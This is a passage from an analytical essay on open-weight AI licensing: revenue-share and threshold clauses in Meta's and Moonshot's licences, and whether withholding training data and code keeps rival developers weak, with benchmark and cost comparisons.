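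Meta also receives a percentage of the revenue that companies earn from hosting Llama, according to a court filing made public in March 2025 in the copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta*. That fits Zuckerberg's account of the user threshold as a way to get paid for resale. But Meta was not then charging businesses for access to its models, so it had little reason to weaken the hosts. Since July 2026 it has sold access to Muse Spark, so it now competes with the companies that need its agreement to host Muse Spark Open.

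Moonshot is in the same position, because it sells K3 through its own service. Suppose a host spends $7 on computing to produce a million tokens. Without a fee, it breaks even by charging $7. If it owes Moonshot 30% of sales, it keeps 70 cents of each dollar and has to charge $10 to break even. Moonshot, with the same computing costs, still breaks even at $7. A revenue share can therefore limit how far hosts undercut the developer. When it does, application companies pay more.

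The prices at launch are consistent with that worry. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Most charged exactly what Moonshot did. 华尔街见闻 also finds the prices unusually close, given that the hosts have different hardware costs and could in theory set their own prices. It adds that there is no evidence of Moonshot fixing prices for its partners, and that DigitalOcean and some others charge slightly less.

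Matching prices on launch day are weak evidence, though. A host with no experience of running K3 might copy the developer's price until it knows its own costs. Computing power was also scarce. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups after K3's debut, and after the K2.5 launch some business customers had offered to commit tens of millions of dollars in spending to get priority. When customers are queuing, a host has little reason to cut its price, whatever the licence requires. A fairer test would compare hosts' prices for K3 over several months with their prices for an MIT-licensed model of similar size, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the DeepSeek prices spread out and fell while the K3 prices stayed together, the revenue share would be the most likely cause.

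The main defence of the fees is that they fund more open releases. Interconnected points out that Chinese labs have given away very expensive models and earned money only from their own services, while other companies collected much of the hosting revenue. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company began releasing weights. Charging larger hosts a fee lets Moonshot keep the weights free for most other users. 华尔街见闻 calculates that if outside clouds sold $1 billion of Kimi services a year, a 20% share would bring Moonshot $200 million.

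That is a reasonable defence if the alternative is another closed model. But the clause doesn't require Moonshot to spend the money on open models, and DeepSeek still releases its weights without such a fee. Moonshot also can't charge much for long if a cheaper model catches up, so the reported 30% may be close to the most it could get.

The agreements also carry a political risk for American hosts. A host that downloads an MIT-licensed Chinese model doesn't have to deal with its developer, and Interconnected cites the export-control expert Peter Harrell's view that courts might not let the US government forbid this. The government could more easily block a contract with Moonshot, because that is a business transaction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, which could end a host's K3 business even if the host had followed the licence.

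### How much the terms matter in practice

Lambert doubts these licences have much effect. Meta required a "Built with" label for Llama and Moonshot has tried something similar, but he writes that "almost no one complies". He expects many companies to ignore the Muse licence too, since no court has tested it and Meta will probably pursue only egregious violations. He thinks licences have not so far determined which models people adopt.

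He is probably right about labels and small developers, since Meta has little to gain from suing a start-up over a missing line on its website. But the thresholds, which most developers disregard, may still bind the few large companies they were written for. Meta and Moonshot can easily identify these companies, whose legal departments read licences before engineers download anything. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are discussing a revenue share with Moonshot, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought they could ignore the clause.

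Lambert's point about adoption also has limits. More than ten providers offered K3 within about a month of its release, so the revenue threshold did not keep hosts away. But a host can adopt a model and still pay more for it, which adoption figures would not show. Lambert himself thinks a complex custom licence is an unnecessary risk for a laboratory trying to win back users.

### Laboratories that make rival models

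A rival laboratory can adapt an open-weight model or distil it into one of its own. Meta barred distilling Llama into competing models until version 3.1, and since then has mainly required that such models carry the Llama name. The Muse licence may be more restrictive. Lambert reads its conditions as applying to the model's outputs and derivatives, which leaves it unclear whether a laboratory can safely use Muse Spark Open to generate training data. The licence does allow internal research.

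K3's licence gives laboratories broad rights to modify the model, but its revenue threshold also applies to "derivative works". A laboratory that adapts K3 and sells access to the result would presumably be running a Model as a Service business. Once its revenue passed $20 million, it would need an agreement with Moonshot, its competitor, to keep selling the adapted model. The clause is irrelevant to a university group, but it gives a start-up hoping to compete with Moonshot a good reason to build on DeepSeek instead.

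## Whether withheld data and code keep rivals weak

DeepSeek's MIT licence excludes nobody, but DeepSeek does not release its training data. Whether that holds a competitor back depends on if it wants to run DeepSeek's model, build an equivalent one or overtake DeepSeek.

A company with enough computing power can run a model, and usually adapt it, using only the weights. For example, a law firm can train a downloaded model further on its own contracts without knowing what data the model was originally trained on. Rebuilding the model takes much more: the training data (or a description good enough to collect it again), the code that filtered the data and trained the model, and the computing power to repeat the training. To overtake the maker, a company also needs something the maker lacks, such as more computing power, better data or a better method, because the maker's old data and code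 would only reproduce the existing model.

### The dependence argument

Critics argue that a company with only a model's weights cannot make the next version itself. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build a fully open AI search agent, applies this reasoning strictly. Although the search model DR Tulu has a public training pipeline, the paper does not count it as fully open, because it starts from weights whose original training data is not fully available.

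Withholding data and code only partly keeps rivals weak. Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026) made a new generation of the Swiss Apertus models by continuing to train the old weights. They added image and audio understanding, and the smaller model's score on a maths test rose from 19.0 to 41.2. Knowing exactly what the old models had learned from must have helped, but the team also needed a supercomputer and trillions of tokens of further training. A rival with those resources could presumably do something similar with Llama, even without its original training data.

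The next premise is that the maker decides whether there will be another version and on what terms. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a company like Meta can stop releasing models or tighten future licences at any time, and Meta's turn to closed models in early 2026 supports this. But users can switch to another maker's weights, so they depend less on any one company than on someone continuing to release good models.

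Critics conclude from these premises that companies building on weights are customers more than rivals. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, analyses the relationship as a value chain, the sequence of firms that each add something to a product. He compares an open release to outsourcing, in which a lead firm lets others do part of the work and may still control them. He calls the lead firm's motive "strategic market openness". But he thinks firms can avoid dependence, since those further down a chain often learn from the leader and move up. He expects even partly open models to transfer technology and skills. His paper offers a framework and doesn't count how many firms have moved up.

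Critics can blame withheld data for the dependence only if publishing data and code would end it. Widder, Whittaker and West, whose 2024 *Nature* article is probably the best-known critique of open AI, give reasons to doubt that it would. According to *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), Widder argues that even "maximally open" releases fail to spread AI research and development, because outsiders still lack data-centre-scale computing power. If that is right, open releases may well entrench the largest companies, but publishing the data would do little to stop it.

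### Computing power against data

Tan and colleagues give a European example of the shortage. Publicly funded projects trained separate models for Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian, Italian and other languages, and split the available computing time so finely that none had enough for a frontier model, a problem that more data would not have solved.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares two models of similar size, Ai2's OLMo 3 7B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Ai2 trained OLMo 3 on 6 trillion tokens, using 2.6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Alibaba used more than six times as many operations for Qwen3. Qwen3 scored 67.2 on a group of maths tests and 46.2 on coding, while OLMo 3 scored 54.6 and 30.9.

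Computing power can't be the whole explanation, though. Falcon H1, an open-weight model in the same comparison, used less than a third as many operations as Qwen3 and scored almost as well, with 65.7 and 45.3. Its internal design differs from OLMo 3's, but when Ai2 tried a design broadly similar to Falcon's with the same computing power as before, the maths score rose by only half a point. That suggests Falcon's advantage came largely from its data and training recipe, which its developer has not fully released. Alternatively, the undisclosed data may have contained problems much like the test questions, which outsiders cannot check.

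The cost of rebuilding a model depends heavily on the size of the training run. As a rough estimate, suppose a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training OLMo 3 7B would then cost about $360,000, and Qwen3 8B about $2.4 million. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.0, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would cost roughly $9 million. These figures leave out staff, experiments and failed runs. At the small end, *Puro-2B* (2026) gives a budget of $5,090 for training a counterpart to Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B on RTX 5090 graphics cards.

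A university consortium can therefore afford to rebuild a small or medium-sized model, and published data and code would save it a lot of work. They would not enable it to overtake Meta, though, because they can't make up for the difference in spending. Foster cites reports that Meta's capital spending on AI is $60 billion to $65 billion.

### What technical reports and outputs pass on

Makers of open-weight models usually publish technical reports, so a rival might learn how a model was trained without getting the data or code. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 yes-or-no items about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 items on average, and the 14 more open ones met 16.07. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because access to data and code affects both the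 grouping and the score. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of the dataset, but none gave the training code or enough information to replicate the data. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases.

Reports are more useful on model design. The Japanese project LLM-jp based its new 8-billion-parameter model on Llama 2's published architecture and its larger model on Qwen3's, and copied some settings from DeepSeek's papers (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, *LLM-jp-4*, 2026). It also drew on the outputs of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which rewrote training material, generated worked reasoning and judged the results.

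Liu and colleagues refused to use outputs from GPT, Claude or Llama because those models' terms conflicted, or might conflict, with their plan to release everything under open licences. This was a problem for using FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, because its developers had used Llama to grade 450,000 pages and then trained a small program to imitate the grades. Liu and colleagues repeated this with Qwen3 and ran the new program over 24.5 billion documents, which took 128 high-end chips about a day and a half. They also rebuilt a maths collection, but got 67.4 billion tokens where the original had 79.4 billion, perhaps partly because the published description left out some details. So a good description can let a rival rebuild a dataset fairly cheaply. The episode also shows that Llama's terms can change what a law-abiding laboratory does, even if most small users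 ignore them.

Using both outputs and reports, LLM-jp brought its models close to their competitors' performance but did not surpass it. Its larger model averaged 0.605 on Japanese tests, level with Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, both released in 2025. In English it scored 0.650, compared with 0.714 for Qwen3-8B and 0.704 for gpt-oss-20b.

### What users say they want

If the people who use open models mostly want weights, withheld data matters less to them. Lee and colleagues studied this question on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and picked heavily discussed threads on openness, adoption and development. One researcher then read and coded this sample. They give its size as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another.

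Forum members disagreed about what "open" means. Some of the members Lee and colleagues call purists wanted the data and code needed to rebuild a model. Other purists cared more about the licence, and argued that open-source software has never had to include every asset, such as its icons, as long as users can substitute their own. Pragmatists welcomed any release they could use, including weights alone. Members chose open models for reasons that included privacy, reliability, freedom from censorship and the chance to experiment, all of which weights can provide.

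The study supports the objection for people who run and adapt models, though it doesn't report what share of members were pragmatists. A forum about running models at home will attract people for whom weights are enough. The study can't show what a laboratory hoping to train a competitor to Llama would want.

### Fully open models as a test

If rivals are weak because developers withhold data and code, fully open models should produce strong rivals. Ai2 has been the most open, releasing every training stage, intermediate version and piece of data behind *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Xu and colleagues did much the same for Apertus 1.5 and published the principles that guide its behaviour, although users must accept a use policy before downloading it. LLM-jp-4 is almost as open, but its developers cannot redistribute some of the Japanese news and web text they used.

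Xu and colleagues tested small models side by side, with extended reasoning switched off. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Release | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (MATH) | Coding (HumanEval) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Fully open, 2026 | 70.5 | 41.2 | 68.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Fully open, 2025 | 67.1 | 59.4 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight, 2024 | 72.4 | 36.6 | 65.1 | 75.0 |
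| Qwen3.5 9B | Open-weight, 2026 | 83.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 84.3 |

The fully open models beat a two-year-old Llama on most of these tests but are well behind Qwen3.5 on everything except following instructions. But according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), one fully open model, trained on AMD chips, matches or beats open-weight models that use a similar number of parameters for each token.

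Fully open models also differ widely in performance. With reasoning switched on, Ai2's OLMo 3.1 32B scored 78.8% on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, while the much larger Apertus 1.5 70B scored 21.7%. Ai2's data and code had been public for most of a year by then, so evidently a team can have access to a better recipe and still not match its results. Xu and colleagues exclude restrictively licensed material, so they may have been unable to use everything Ai2 published, but the size of the gap suggests that skill and priorities matter too.

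Other developers do reuse the data. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues took nearly 150 billion tokens of books, academic papers and Reddit posts from Ai2's collections, and far more text from FineWeb and NVIDIA's synthetic datasets. Most of what they borrowed came from stand-alone datasets, some published by companies that sell AI products. The strongest example is the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tan and colleagues say LAION, a non-profit that published billions of captioned image links, made it possible, and that such community-built models matched or beat similar closed ones when they came out. Open data created a serious rival there, but training an image model then cost far less than training a leading language model does now.

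No fully open language model is near the frontier. Ai2's latest release, announced in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026, consists of five small research models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. The strongest challengers to the closed laboratories are open-weight developers that keep their own data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source AI Definition. The report puts open models about four months behind closed ones. Companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek got that close without OpenAI's or Anthropic's training data, so withholding data has not stopped well-funded rivals from nearly catching up. It probably hurts poorer rivals more, because they can't afford to recreate the data.

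### Copyright, privacy and secrecy

A company may withhold data for reasons unrelated to rivals, mainly the copyright and privacy problems that kept the Open Source Initiative from requiring its release. Tan and colleagues note that legal uncertainty makes sharing data risky even among open projects. Researchers have extracted personal information from trained models, and publishing the training data would expose far more of it. For this reason, Meta could hardly publish the Facebook and Instagram posts used to train Llama 4. The Apertus team removed personal information from its data and honoured websites' requests not to be crawled, even for pages collected before the request.

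Llama's documentation fits a legal motive for withholding data fairly well. Islam and Zaman found that Meta's report on the first Llama named its data sources and their proportions, and that later reports did not. Details of how Meta processed the data disappeared with Llama 2 but returned with Llama 3.1. A company worried mainly about competitors would be more likely to hide its processing methods, which they could copy, than the names of its sources, which are most useful to someone preparing a lawsuit.

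None of the 27 open-weight releases in the audit provided training code. Copyright and privacy don't explain this, because the code doesn't contain the books or personal records that training data can. Some companies may not want to tidy up their code for outsiders, but it seems more likely that they want to protect their know-how.

If companies withhold training data for legal reasons, the data is just as hard for rivals to get, but the remedy is different. If a government forced companies to publish the data, those facing lawsuits might stop releasing weights, the part that helps rivals most. Clearer copyright rules would address the cause, as would public datasets that anyone may lawfully train on. Tan and colleagues argue for public funding of data and computing power together, which makes sense because a small laboratory can do little with data alone. Training code carries neither legal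 risk, so a government could more reasonably ask companies to publish it.
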